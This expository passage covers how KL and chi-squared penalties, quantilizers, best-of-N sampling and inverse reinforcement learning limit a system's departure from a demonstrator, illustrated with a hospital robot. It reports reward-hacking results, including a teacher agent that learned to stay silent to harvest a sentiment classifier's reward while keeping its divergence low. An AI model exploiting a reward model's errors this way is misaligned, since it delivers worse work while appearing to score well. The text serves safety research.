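Suppose the hospital adds β ln D(a) to the score of each route, so that rarer routes lose more points, and the robot takes the route with the highest total. With β = 1, the totals are 0.3 for A, 1.1 for B and 2.7 for C, so the robot always takes C, which goes through intensive care. It takes B when β is between about 2.2 and 4.5, and A when β = 5.

For any β, the robot puts all its probability on one route a (except at exact ties), so its density ratio there is 1/D(a). In the hospital this is at least 2. If the porter had a thousand equally common routes, the ratio would be 1,000 for every β. A bonus for common actions therefore does not keep the density ratio small.

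A KL penalty applies to the whole list of probabilities. Writing out the divergence shows how the two objectives differ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{S}[U(a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,D)\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{S}[\,U(a)+\beta\ln D(a)\,]\;+\;\beta\,H(S)$$

The first term on the right is the expected log-probability score. The second is β times the entropy of S, H(S) = −Σ S(a) ln S(a), which is zero for a strategy that always takes the same action and grows as the strategy spreads out. Because of the entropy term, the best strategy is a mixture:

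$$S_\beta(a)=\frac{D(a)\,e^{U(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a D(a)\,e^{U(a)/\beta}$$

S_β is optimal because the penalised score of any strategy S can be written as β ln Z − β KL(S‖S_β), which is highest when S = S_β. β is the weight on the penalty, so a larger β keeps the robot closer to the porter.

| Rule | Strategy on A, B, C | Expected explicit reward | Largest ratio | KL divergence | Guarantee (hidden harms only, k = 0.5) |
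|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, β = 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 5 | 10 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Log-probability, β = 5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.69 | 0 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.07, 0.15, 0.77 | 4.25 | 7.7 | 1.30 | 0.38 |
| KL penalty, β = 5 | 0.41, 0.40, 0.18 | 2.14 | 1.8 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The KL penalty does better than log-probability scoring, but in this example no value of β improves on imitation's guarantee of 1.3. The quantilizer with q = 0.5 guarantees 1.6. The exponential weights give their largest density ratio to route C alone, whereas the quantilizer gives its largest ratio to both B and C without increasing the worst-case loss.

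### Small divergence, large loss

Suppose the porter also takes a tunnel once in a million trips, and a robot takes it once in a thousand. The density ratio is 1,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). If all hidden effects are harms and k is 0.5, a trip through the tunnel could cause a hidden loss of 500,000 points. The robot's expected hidden loss is then up to 500 points per trip, compared with 0.5 for the porter.

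If the porter takes the tunnel only once in a trillion trips, the divergence roughly triples, to 0.02 nats, while the possible loss grows a millionfold. When a robot moves a small probability ε onto an outcome with demonstrator probability p, the divergence is roughly ε ln(ε/p) and the possible loss is kε/p. The loss can therefore grow without limit as p shrinks, even if ε shrinks enough to keep the divergence close to zero.

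A penalised optimiser moves probability onto a rare action only if the action scores well enough. With β = 1, the tunnel would have to score about 9.9 to become a thousand times more frequent, which means a trip of eight seconds. A working stopwatch will never record such a short trip. But a learned reward model may give an absurdly high score to an answer unlike anything in its training data. Whether the penalty can limit the effect of such errors depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

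### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as U = V + X, where V is true performance and X is the error. Since performance is U + I, the error X is the implicit loss. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, meaning that e^{tx} times that probability goes to infinity for every t > 0.

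Their first theorem covers scores that are heavy-tailed under the reference policy and have a finite mean. For any target and any positive ε, some policy has an expected score above the target and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε. They prove this by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of scores above t to c/t, for a constant c. This adds at least about c to the average score, while the divergence goes to zero as t grows.

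For example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1. Raising the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred adds about 20 to the average score and produces a divergence of 0.08 nats. Raising the probability of errors above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 adds the same 20 points but produces a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. This does not work with normally distributed errors, because extreme errors become rare so quickly that getting the same gain from larger ones requires more divergence.

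For a heavy-tailed score, the sum Z in the exponentially weighted strategy is infinite for every β. There is then no best strategy, because the penalised score can be made arbitrarily high however strong the penalty is.

The effect on true performance, V, depends on the tails of V. If V is light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues show that a strategy with almost no divergence has almost the same average V as the reference. The system can then achieve an enormous score while performing no better than the model it started from, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. Despite the name, the optimisation in this case is wasted but does no more harm than the reference policy already does. Further harm requires heavy-tailed losses, in which case applying the first theorem to −V gives strategies with arbitrarily small divergence and arbitrarily bad performance.

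Their positive result is that true performance grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit. The printed proof assumes this conclusion in its last step, but there is a short argument for normal tails. The weight e^{(V+X)/β} is the product of e^{V/β} and e^{X/β}, so when V and X are independent, the strategy shifts V exactly as it would if the score had no error.

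Independence matters a great deal. In one of the paper's examples, V is normal with standard deviation 1, and X is normal with standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero for every value of V. Yet almost all very high scores come from large errors, which occur only when V is at most 1, so selecting for ever higher scores cannot raise average performance above about 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among these outcomes the selection still favours higher V, so the limit is 1.)

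A quantilizer can have the same problem as a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues consider a system that keeps only outcomes that score above a threshold, as a quantilizer with a very small q does. If the error in the score is independent of performance and has a sufficiently heavier tail than performance does, average performance returns to the reference level as the threshold rises, because the system ends up selecting for errors.

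To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) with each model, and used the larger model to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal in most tests, but the evidence was ambiguous for the larger model on random strings.

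Random samples give little information about the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token strings with very high scores. A policy that copied the Llama model 99% of the time and otherwise produced the highest-scoring string found would have a divergence of about 13 nats, but would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Selecting ordinary outputs with high scores would raise it far more for the same divergence.

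These tests make catastrophic Goodhart look unlikely for those two models, but they do not show that the KL penalty works. They measured the tail of the score, which is only indirect evidence about the tail of the error, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) had earlier found that optimising small reward models eventually lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because errors and quality are not independent.

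A designer can rule out heavy tails by capping the score. This is harmless if very high scores are always errors. But a trading program with capped rewards scores the same for a huge loss as for a large one, so the cap creates a new implicit loss.

### A penalty towards a learned model

So far the reference policy has been the demonstrator's true distribution D. In practice it is a model trained on records of her actions, and a policy that is close to the model may be far from D.

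Suppose the porter never enters the operating theatre, but a model of her behaviour gives the route through it a probability of 0.001 because there are too few records to rule it out. The porter's divergence from the model is only 0.001 nats, which is excellent by the usual standard. A robot that follows the model exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the porter is infinite. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that two policies can both be within any small distance of a third and still be infinitely far from each other.

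Training does not prevent this because it limits the divergence in the wrong direction. Prediction training keeps KL(porter‖model) small, which strongly penalises a model for giving almost no probability to things the porter does, but only slightly for giving a little probability to things she never does. A safety guarantee requires KL(robot‖porter) to be small, which depends on the small probabilities given to things she never does.

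Their main theorem shows why more records need not solve the problem. It concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator. A hypothesis whose program is n bits long starts with a weight of 2 to the power −n, and the imitator predicts with the weighted mixture of all of them.

For any hypothesis about the porter, there is a modified version in which she behaves the same until the first power cut and afterwards does whatever maximises the robot's reward. If the modification adds Δ bits to the program, the new hypothesis starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Both hypotheses predict the same actions until the first power cut, so no amount of data from before then changes their relative weight.

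When the power fails, a share of at least 2^−Δ of the mixture predicts reward maximisation. A policy with this share diverges from the mixture by at most Δ bits. The robot can therefore get arbitrarily close to the maximum reward with a total divergence of about Δ bits, even if the porter would never behave that way. The extra program must describe the reward function, the triggering event, the target and a search for a good plan, so Δ is small if these descriptions are short.

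Additional records help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. More data therefore barely makes it easier to set a divergence limit that would exclude near-maximal reward.

They do not conclude that another distance would be better. Under a limit on total variation distance, an optimiser raises the probability only of actions that maximise the expected reward, even when the reference is the trusted policy itself. KL divergence at least ensures that actions that are impossible under the reference stay impossible.

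#### The silent teacher

They tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. After each student reply, a small classifier rated how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

Mixtral was also the reference policy. An ordinary penalty stopped restraining the agent once it had found a rewarding strategy, and a stronger penalty prevented it from learning anything. The researchers therefore designed the agent so that its total divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 10 nats per conversation in some runs and 20 in others.

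The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student usually is too, and the classifier rates an empty reply as neutral, worth a reward of 0.5. Empty replies are also short, so more rewards fit into a conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit in even more rewards. A budget of 10 nats was too small for this change, and the agent was silent less consistently.

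Most of the divergence occurred in the first few replies. Once a conversation contains several empty replies, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so further empty replies add almost no divergence. In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. An agent's behaviour can therefore change completely while its average divergence per token stays low, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor the total divergence.

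GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts and judged unmodified Mixtral the better teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89% of those with the 20-nat agents.

The researchers doubt that even one human teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a friendly student with silence. An agent that always does what people do once in 22,000 conversations diverges from them by 10 nats, so the researchers infer that the agents were further from real teachers than from the model. This is plausible, but it rests on a judgment about the training data, not a measurement.

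The experiment supports the claims that an imitator gives some probability to simple behaviour that people would not show, and that an optimiser can exploit this while incurring only a small penalty. It does not test whether near-maximal reward generally requires only a short program, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. Cohen and colleagues also state that both Mixtral and their training method are too weak to validate the theorem directly, and that the theorem's ideal imitator is unrealistic. As a remedy, they propose a conservative imitator that asks for help when unsure, but they do not test it experimentally in the paper.

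#### When the imitator is too certain

A learned reference can also fail in the opposite way. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied imitators that predicted each movement of a simulated robot as a normal distribution. The predicted variance fell to almost zero far from the demonstrations, where the imitators should have been least certain.

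The KL divergence between two normal distributions includes the squared difference between their means, divided by twice the reference variance. If the means differ by 1, this term is 50 when the reference's standard deviation is 0.1 and 5,000 when it is 0.01. The penalty then forces the robot towards predictions that have no basis in the demonstrations, and training becomes slow and unstable. A reference based on Gaussian processes, whose variance grows away from the data, avoided the problem and gave much better results.

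The same penalty can be too weak where an imitator is uncertain and too strong where it is wrongly confident. Changing the penalty's formula cannot correct the imitator, but it can reduce how far an optimiser exploits actions that the reference policy rarely takes.

### Chi-squared penalties

If the penalty is β/2 times the chi-squared divergence instead of β times the KL divergence, the best strategy is

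$$S(a)=D(a)\,\max\Bigl\{0,\;\frac{U(a)-\lambda}{\beta}\Bigr\}$$

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The density ratio now grows in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially. In the hospital, β = 1 gives λ = 0.8 and the strategy (0.1, 0.48, 0.42), with a largest ratio of 4.2.

This is the same robot that outperforms the porter under every performance function that correlates positively with the score. As long as the penalty is strong enough that no route drops out, each route's density ratio is 1 + (score − average score)/β. The robot's gain over the porter is then the covariance between score and performance, divided by β, so it is positive whenever the two correlate positively. In the hospital, this holds for every β of at least 0.8.

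A KL penalty does not have this property. In the earlier case, true performance is 0 on A, 100 on B and −20 on C, so the porter averages 38 and the chi-squared robot 39.6. With β near 1.7, the KL robot chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.22, 0.32 and 0.46, and earns the same explicit reward as the chi-squared robot, about 3.16. Its true performance averages only about 22.5, because the exponential weights shift too many trips to C. It outperforms the porter only when β exceeds about 23, where its choices are almost the same as hers.

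*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) compares the two penalties for language models whose reward ranges from 0 to R. Under a KL penalty, the density ratio can be on the order of exp(R/β). Under a mixture of a chi-squared and a KL penalty, it is at most on the order of 1 + R/β. When R/β = 10, exp(R/β) is about 22,000 and 1 + R/β is 11.

One of their examples shows how this matters when data are missing. Half the time, a demonstrator takes a safe action worth 0.5. She takes each of two rare actions once in 200 times, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. Everything else she does is worth 0. If neither rare action appears in the training data, the reward model may confuse them and score the worthless one highest.

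With β = 0.1, the KL strategy takes the worthless rare action about 60% of the time. Its true performance averages 0.20, worse than the demonstrator's 0.255. With a chi-squared penalty and the same β, the strategy takes that action about 3.5% of the time and averages 0.48. Tuning β separately for each penalty brings the averages closer, to 0.42 for KL and 0.49 for chi-squared. In a more elaborate version of the example, the paper proves that no β makes the KL penalty perform well.

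#### Penalising actions or visits

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used a chi-squared penalty to prove a lower bound on true performance. Liu and colleagues later tightened this bound. *Correlated Proxies* also compared different penalties in practice. An action penalty compares what the policy and the reference would do in the same situation, while a visit penalty compares how often each reaches a situation and takes an action there.

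The difference between an action penalty and a visit penalty matters in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the explicit reward included the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step stayed close to it by the action measure, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. A visit penalty would be large here, because the reference policy rarely lets glucose reach such levels.

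The researchers trained policies in five settings, with five runs for each penalty and each strength. The table gives the median true performance at the best strength, where higher is better.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
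| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

Every penalty in the table prevented the collapse that occurred without one. For glucose, penalising visits instead of actions made a much larger difference than replacing KL with chi-squared. In the pandemic and gridworld columns, chi-squared did better than KL only when the penalty applied to visits. However, the best pandemic result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on visits to states, ignoring the actions taken there.

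For the language model, the two kinds of penalty are the same because each response counts as a single action. Chi-squared outperformed KL there by only 0.13, with a standard deviation across runs of 0.27 for KL and 0.07 for chi-squared. "True" performance was the score from a larger reward model. The researchers did not train directly on that model because they found that a policy could exploit it too.

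Laidlaw and colleagues also selected the best strength β for each penalty by its true performance, which a designer cannot observe. The results therefore show what each penalty can achieve with good tuning, and a hospital that has to guess β may do much worse. They expect the distinction between actions and visits to become important for language models that use tools or hold long conversations, where a small change early on can lead to situations the reference would almost never reach.

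### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling also limits how far a system can move from a reference model, and it needs no further training. It returns any given answer at most N times as often as the reference model does, so the KL divergence from the reference model is at most ln N. For 8,192 samples this limit is only about 9 nats, although the system may return some answers thousands of times more often than the reference model does.

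Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out what this means for true quality. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the reference model's ordinary answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error on the returned answers is at most

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim S}\!\left[\frac{S(a)}{D(a)}\right]}\;\varepsilon\;\le\;\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

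A larger N makes the sample more likely to contain a good answer, but it also raises this limit on the error. The paper proves that in some cases the actual shortfall grows with the square root of N. A developer who knew the right N could stop in time, but the right N differs between prompts and depends on quantities that nobody observes.

Even with the best choice of N, best-of-N can leave a larger shortfall than necessary. In the worst case, its shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), where ε is the reward model's error, while the best possible method achieves a shortfall proportional to ε. If the error falls by a factor of 1,000, the shortfall of best-of-N falls by a factor of only 100. The difference largely disappears when no good answer is much rarer under the reference model than under the policy one hopes to match.

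Their alternative draws samples in the same way but accepts an answer with a probability based on the chi-squared formula above. For a fixed β, more samples bring the system closer to the chi-squared strategy. Unlike best-of-N, it does not optimise harder just because more computing is available.

They tested both methods with several small language models. The table shows the percentage change in Phi-3-Mini's accuracy relative to its ordinary answers. The tasks are school mathematics (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry questions from a broad exam set (MMLU), and harder mathematics (MATH). Each cell lists best-of-N with 8,192 samples first and the chi-squared method second.

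| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 / 0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | 3.3 / 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 4.1 / 5.6 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 15.4 / 18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.1 / 12.0 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 41.7 / 41.5 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | 13.1 / 12.4 | 16.2 / 21.1 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

With the weakest reward model, the accuracy of best-of-N on school mathematics first rose with N and then fell below the accuracy without selection, even as the reward model's score kept rising. The chi-squared method avoided most of this drop in accuracy. With better reward models, the two methods often performed equally well, and many of the differences were within the margin of error.

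The comparison somewhat favours the chi-squared method, because Huang and colleagues chose its best β but fixed N at a very large value. In most cases, replacing the weakest reward model with a better one improved accuracy far more than changing the selection method. The language models date from 2023 and 2024. Every answer in these tasks is either right or wrong, so the tests cannot measure how either method handles a rare but very harmful answer.

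## What inverse reinforcement learning can infer from demonstrations

Quantilizers and penalties use how often the porter takes each route, but not why she takes it. Inverse reinforcement learning adds a model of how she chooses a route and uses it to infer her total reward, R(a) = U(a) + I(a). The feasible reward set contains every reward function that fits her behaviour under a given model. If this set is small enough, it limits the loss from departing from her behaviour, even where k-adequacy alone does not.

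### A porter who always chooses the best route

Suppose the porter never takes a route if a better one is available. She takes A, B and C, so all three must have the same total reward r. Their implicit rewards are then r − 1, r − 2 and r − 5, which cancel the differences in score.

A robot can now use the three routes in any proportions and perform as well as she does. With k = 0.5, her average total reward is at least 1.3, so r is at least 1.3. Even a robot that always goes through intensive care is therefore guaranteed at least 1.3. The two-action construction behind Theorem 10 fails because it requires one of her routes to be much worse than another. But if her routes are equally good, the robot gains nothing by changing the proportions.

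Even under this model, the operating theatre, which she never enters, may be worse than her routes by any amount M.

Multiplying the total reward by a positive number leaves the best routes unchanged. If rewards of 0 on her three routes and −1 on the theatre fit her behaviour, so do rewards of 0 and −1,000,000. A strategy's regret is the gap between its expected reward and that of the best available strategy, so it changes by the same factor. Any positive regret can therefore be arbitrarily large unless something else fixes the scale. An engineer who only wants the best route can ignore this, but the hospital can't, because it has to weigh hidden losses against minutes saved.

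Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that a constant reward fits any demonstrations because it makes every policy optimal. They describe how Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell handled this ambiguity in 2000, by identifying the rewards that make the observed policy optimal and then picking the one that separates it most widely from other policies. This rule avoids the constant reward, but the porter's trips give no evidence that the reward it picks is the true one.

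In tasks of many steps, the feasible set has a precise description, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out for policies that take every optimal action at least sometimes. Choose any number Ψ(s) as the value of being in each state s. A reward function fits if

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\bigl[\,R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Psi(s')\,\bigr]\;\le\;\Psi(s)\qquad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

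with equality for the optimal actions and only for those. The rewards of all other actions can be as low as we like. In states that the demonstrator never visits, even the requirement about which actions are optimal disappears. The rewards there only have to be low enough that she has no reason to go and collect them.

### A porter who usually chooses the better route

The more common model is the exponential one that Murphy describes, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which mistakes are rarer the more reward they lose. In its general form, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(R(a)/τ), where the temperature τ measures how careless the porter is. A's advantage over C is then τ ln(D(A)/D(C)), or 1.61τ, which is about 1.6 points when τ = 1.

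We can also compare any strategy on the support with the porter's own:

$$\mathbb{E}_{S}[R]-\mathbb{E}_{D}[R]\;=\;\tau\sum_a\bigl(S(a)-D(a)\bigr)\ln D(a)$$

| Strategy on A, B, C | Performance relative to the porter, τ = 1 |
|---|---|
| Always A: 1, 0, 0 | +0.25 |
| Timid: 0.49, 0.4, 0.11 | −0.02 |
| Bold: 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | −0.16 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5: 0, 0.8, 0.2 | −0.25 |
| Always C: 0, 0, 1 | −1.36 |

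The explicit reward does not appear in the formula because it adds no information once we can infer the total reward from the porter's frequencies. The best strategy is then to take her favourite route every time. With k = 0.5, this strategy guarantees 1.3 + 0.25 = 1.55, which is more than imitation guarantees. Under k-adequacy alone, it had no guarantee.

The improvement comes from treating her trips on B and C as mistakes. If she varies her route on purpose, perhaps to avoid disturbing the same people too often, a robot that always takes A may do worse than she does.

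When the Boltzmann model is right, it limits losses on rare routes far more tightly than k-adequacy does. With τ = 1, a route that the porter takes once in a million trips is about 13 points worse than A. K-adequacy with hidden harms only would allow a loss of 500,000 on the same route. Boltzmann rationality is therefore one reason to expect the logarithmic losses that a KL penalty covers.

If the temperature τ is unknown, the limit disappears, because the bold robot loses 0.161τ per trip and τ could be large. A very careless porter, whose τ is large, might choose A only slightly more often even though much more is at stake. Her ranking of the routes is the same for every τ, so a robot that always takes A still does at least as well as she does. The hospital could estimate τ if it knew of two routes that had the same hidden effects but differed in length by one minute. If she took the shorter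 one 2.7 times as often, τ would be 1.

The theatre is a problem for this model too, because the model assigns a positive probability to every action with a finite reward. If a record of 1,000 trips contains no visit to the theatre, the true frequency of visits is probably below 0.003, which would make the theatre at least 5.1τ worse than A. It might be a million times worse than that, because the record sets no upper limit on the loss, and a longer record without a visit would only raise the lower limit.

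### Choices with later consequences

When one choice affects the next, the porter weighs the immediate reward against the value of where the choice leads. Cao and colleagues study a demonstrator who maximises total reward plus a bonus for randomness. They assume that the observer knows the temperature and how the environment works, and that every action has a positive probability in every state. If π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and P(s'|s, a) the probability that it leads to state s', then the rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

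$$R(s,a)\;=\;\tau\ln\pi(a\,|\,s)\;+\;v(s)\;-\;\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\,|\,s,a)\,v(s')$$

where v can be any function of the state. With n states and m actions there are nm unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(m − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknown.

Suppose the porter has to stop at a disinfection bay after each trip through intensive care, and the discount factor is 0.9. A reward of −9 for the trip affects her choice of route exactly as much as a reward of −10 at the bay one step later, so inverse reinforcement learning cannot infer from her choices where the harm occurs. If the robot must stop at the bay too, both rewards rank all policies identically. But if the robot disinfects itself on the way and skips the bay, the first reward function penalizes the route by 9 points and the second does not penalize it at all.

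Many methods resolve this ambiguity without evidence. Cao and colleagues point out that popular maximum-entropy methods in effect take v to be constant, which means assuming that the demonstrator considers only immediate rewards.

Rewards that depend on the outcome of an action create a further ambiguity. If a porter's trip wakes a patient half the time, a reward of 1,000 when the patient sleeps and −1,000 when the patient wakes averages zero, the same as no reward, so the porter's choices fit either. If a noisier robot wakes the patient 60% of the time, the large gains and losses no longer cancel, as in Theorem 10, and the first reward averages −200 while the second is still zero. Skalse and colleagues proved that when the robot's actions have different outcome probabilities from the demonstrator's, the feasible set allows any expected reward.

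Watching the porter under different conditions can help. Cao and colleagues proved that observing behavior in two sufficiently different environments, or in some cases under two different discount rates, is enough to identify the reward up to a constant. If the hospital closes the disinfection bay for a month and the porter starts using route C more often, the harm was probably at the bay. The value of k is still undetermined, because it depends on the unknown constant.

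None of this work determines the reward in unvisited states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to continuous states and actions, such as steering angles, but demonstrations still leave the reward undetermined on every event that has zero probability under the demonstrator's policy.

### A porter of unknown rationality

Both models assume that the porter tends to do what is good. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. The pair fits her if p(R) is the policy she follows. To separate this problem from a lack of data, they suppose the observer already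 knows her policy perfectly.

The feasible set then contains every reward function, and more observation cannot shrink it, because any R can be paired with a planner that produces the porter's habits whatever the reward is.

Reversing both the planner and the reward creates a more troubling ambiguity than a planner that ignores its reward. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does for each reward function what p would do for its negative. If p and R fit the porter's behaviour, so do −p and −R, because the two minus signs cancel. A porter who wants to protect patients and does so competently behaves exactly like one who wants to disturb them but always does the opposite of what that would require. If the true reward is −R, a robot that maximises R chooses the worst available policy.

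#### At least half the maximal regret

The robot's possible loss in this situation depends on how large rewards can be. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict rewards to the range from −1 to 1, so regret stays finite. For any policy, some reward function gives it at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. They take this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, where rewards lie between 0 and 1.

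The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. Let M and m be the highest and lowest expected total rewards that any policy can achieve under R, and let J be the robot's. The robot's regret under R is M − J. Under −R, the best achievable total is −m and the robot gets −J, so its regret is J − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Applying this to the R with the largest M − m gives the bound.

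On a single trip, M − m is at most 2, so every robot has a worst-case regret of at least 1. With three routes, the worst case is always above 1. An adversary can give a reward of 1 to the route the robot takes least often and −1 to the other two. The regret is then twice the probability that the robot takes one of those two, which is 2 for the robot that always takes C and 1.8 for an exact imitator of the porter. A robot that picks evenly among the three routes has the lowest possible worst-case regret, about 1.33. Imitation is no longer the safest strategy, because nothing now connects what the porter does with what is good.

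Regret measures how far a strategy's reward falls short of the best possible strategy's. The loss from departing from the porter's behavior is a different quantity, and here it is small. When total rewards lie between −1 and 1, moving one trip in ten from A to C lowers the average reward per trip by at most 0.2, whatever the porter's planner is. If rewards were unbounded, both this loss and the regret could be arbitrarily large.

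k-adequacy excludes some of the reversed rewards, but only by fixing their level. Suppose the true total rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 1, in the hospital's own units and without the limit of 1. The porter averages 1.5, above the required 1.3. The negatives average −1.5 and fail the condition. Add 3 to each of them, however, and we get 1, 2 and 2, which averages 1.5 again and ranks A last instead of first.

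#### Whether simplicity helps

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that describes them both. They then construct three absurd explanations of any policy:

- a planner that always produces this policy, with a reward of zero for everything
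- a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else
- a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else

Under the first of these, the robot has no preferences. Under the second, it copies the person, and under the third, it does anything except what she does.

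All three absurd explanations are close to the minimum length. A program can take any explanation that fits, apply that explanation's planner to its reward to get the policy, and then build each absurd explanation from the policy in a few more steps. If those steps add at most c bits, each absurd explanation is at most c bits longer than the simplest explanation that fits. The reversed explanation, with −p and −R, is also within c bits of the original.

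The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the true planner and reward, while every alternative pair needs an enormous program. The lengths of the shortest programs for the same pair in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which the steps above take only short programs. This requirement is mild because common languages can express a change of sign or a search for the highest value in a line or two.

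They also argue that the explanation a sensible person would accept is much longer than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would favor the absurd ones. The sensible explanation would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and individuals sometimes change their minds about it. The claim about length is a conjecture. But even if it is false, the problem of the reversed explanation remains, because simplicity cannot distinguish between two explanations of almost equal length.

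People infer each other's wishes every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they can do so because they share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone does not supply these beliefs. Asking the porter what she wants doesn't avoid the problem by itself, because her answers are also behaviour that a planner and a reward function would have to explain.

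The hospital can easily accept the weakest normative assumption, that the porter does not systematically do the opposite of what she wants. This assumption rules out the reversed explanation but does not determine how the robot should behave. If she takes the basement corridor half the time, she may be protecting patients, collecting blood units or following an old habit, and each explanation would require a different robot.

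### When the model is slightly wrong

No model of the porter will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model can produce a large error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

The discouraging result applies to continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, in KL divergence in every state and for every reward. The records contain her most likely actions, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the maximum that the parameter range allows. The construction puts a narrow spike of probability on each recorded action. These spikes hardly change her overall behaviour, but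 they completely change how well each candidate reward explains the records.

Hong and colleagues point out that real people are unlikely to have spikes at exactly the recorded angles. The encouraging result excludes such spikes by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, once raising a parameter starts to make an action less likely, raising it further cannot make the action more likely again. The expected squared error is then at most 2/c times the KL divergence between the demonstrator and the model, where c measures how strongly the function curves. But Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation task that violates this assumption.

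In experiments, the error in the inferred reward grew smoothly with the error in the assumed model of human behavior. Researchers simulated people who underestimate chance events, value the near future too highly or are still learning the task. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, and trained a policy to imitate them. The closer the assumed model came to this policy, the more accurate the inferred reward became. But each task had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, which left little room for ambiguity. The improved models were also mixtures that included the imitation policy, and designers usually have much less information about human error than that policy provides.

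Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring error by the distance between reward parameters. Two rewards can be far apart and rank all policies identically, if one is a large multiple of the other, or very close and rank them in opposite orders, if both are tiny and have opposite signs. Their measure removes differences that do not affect how policies rank and rescales the rest. It ranges from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones.

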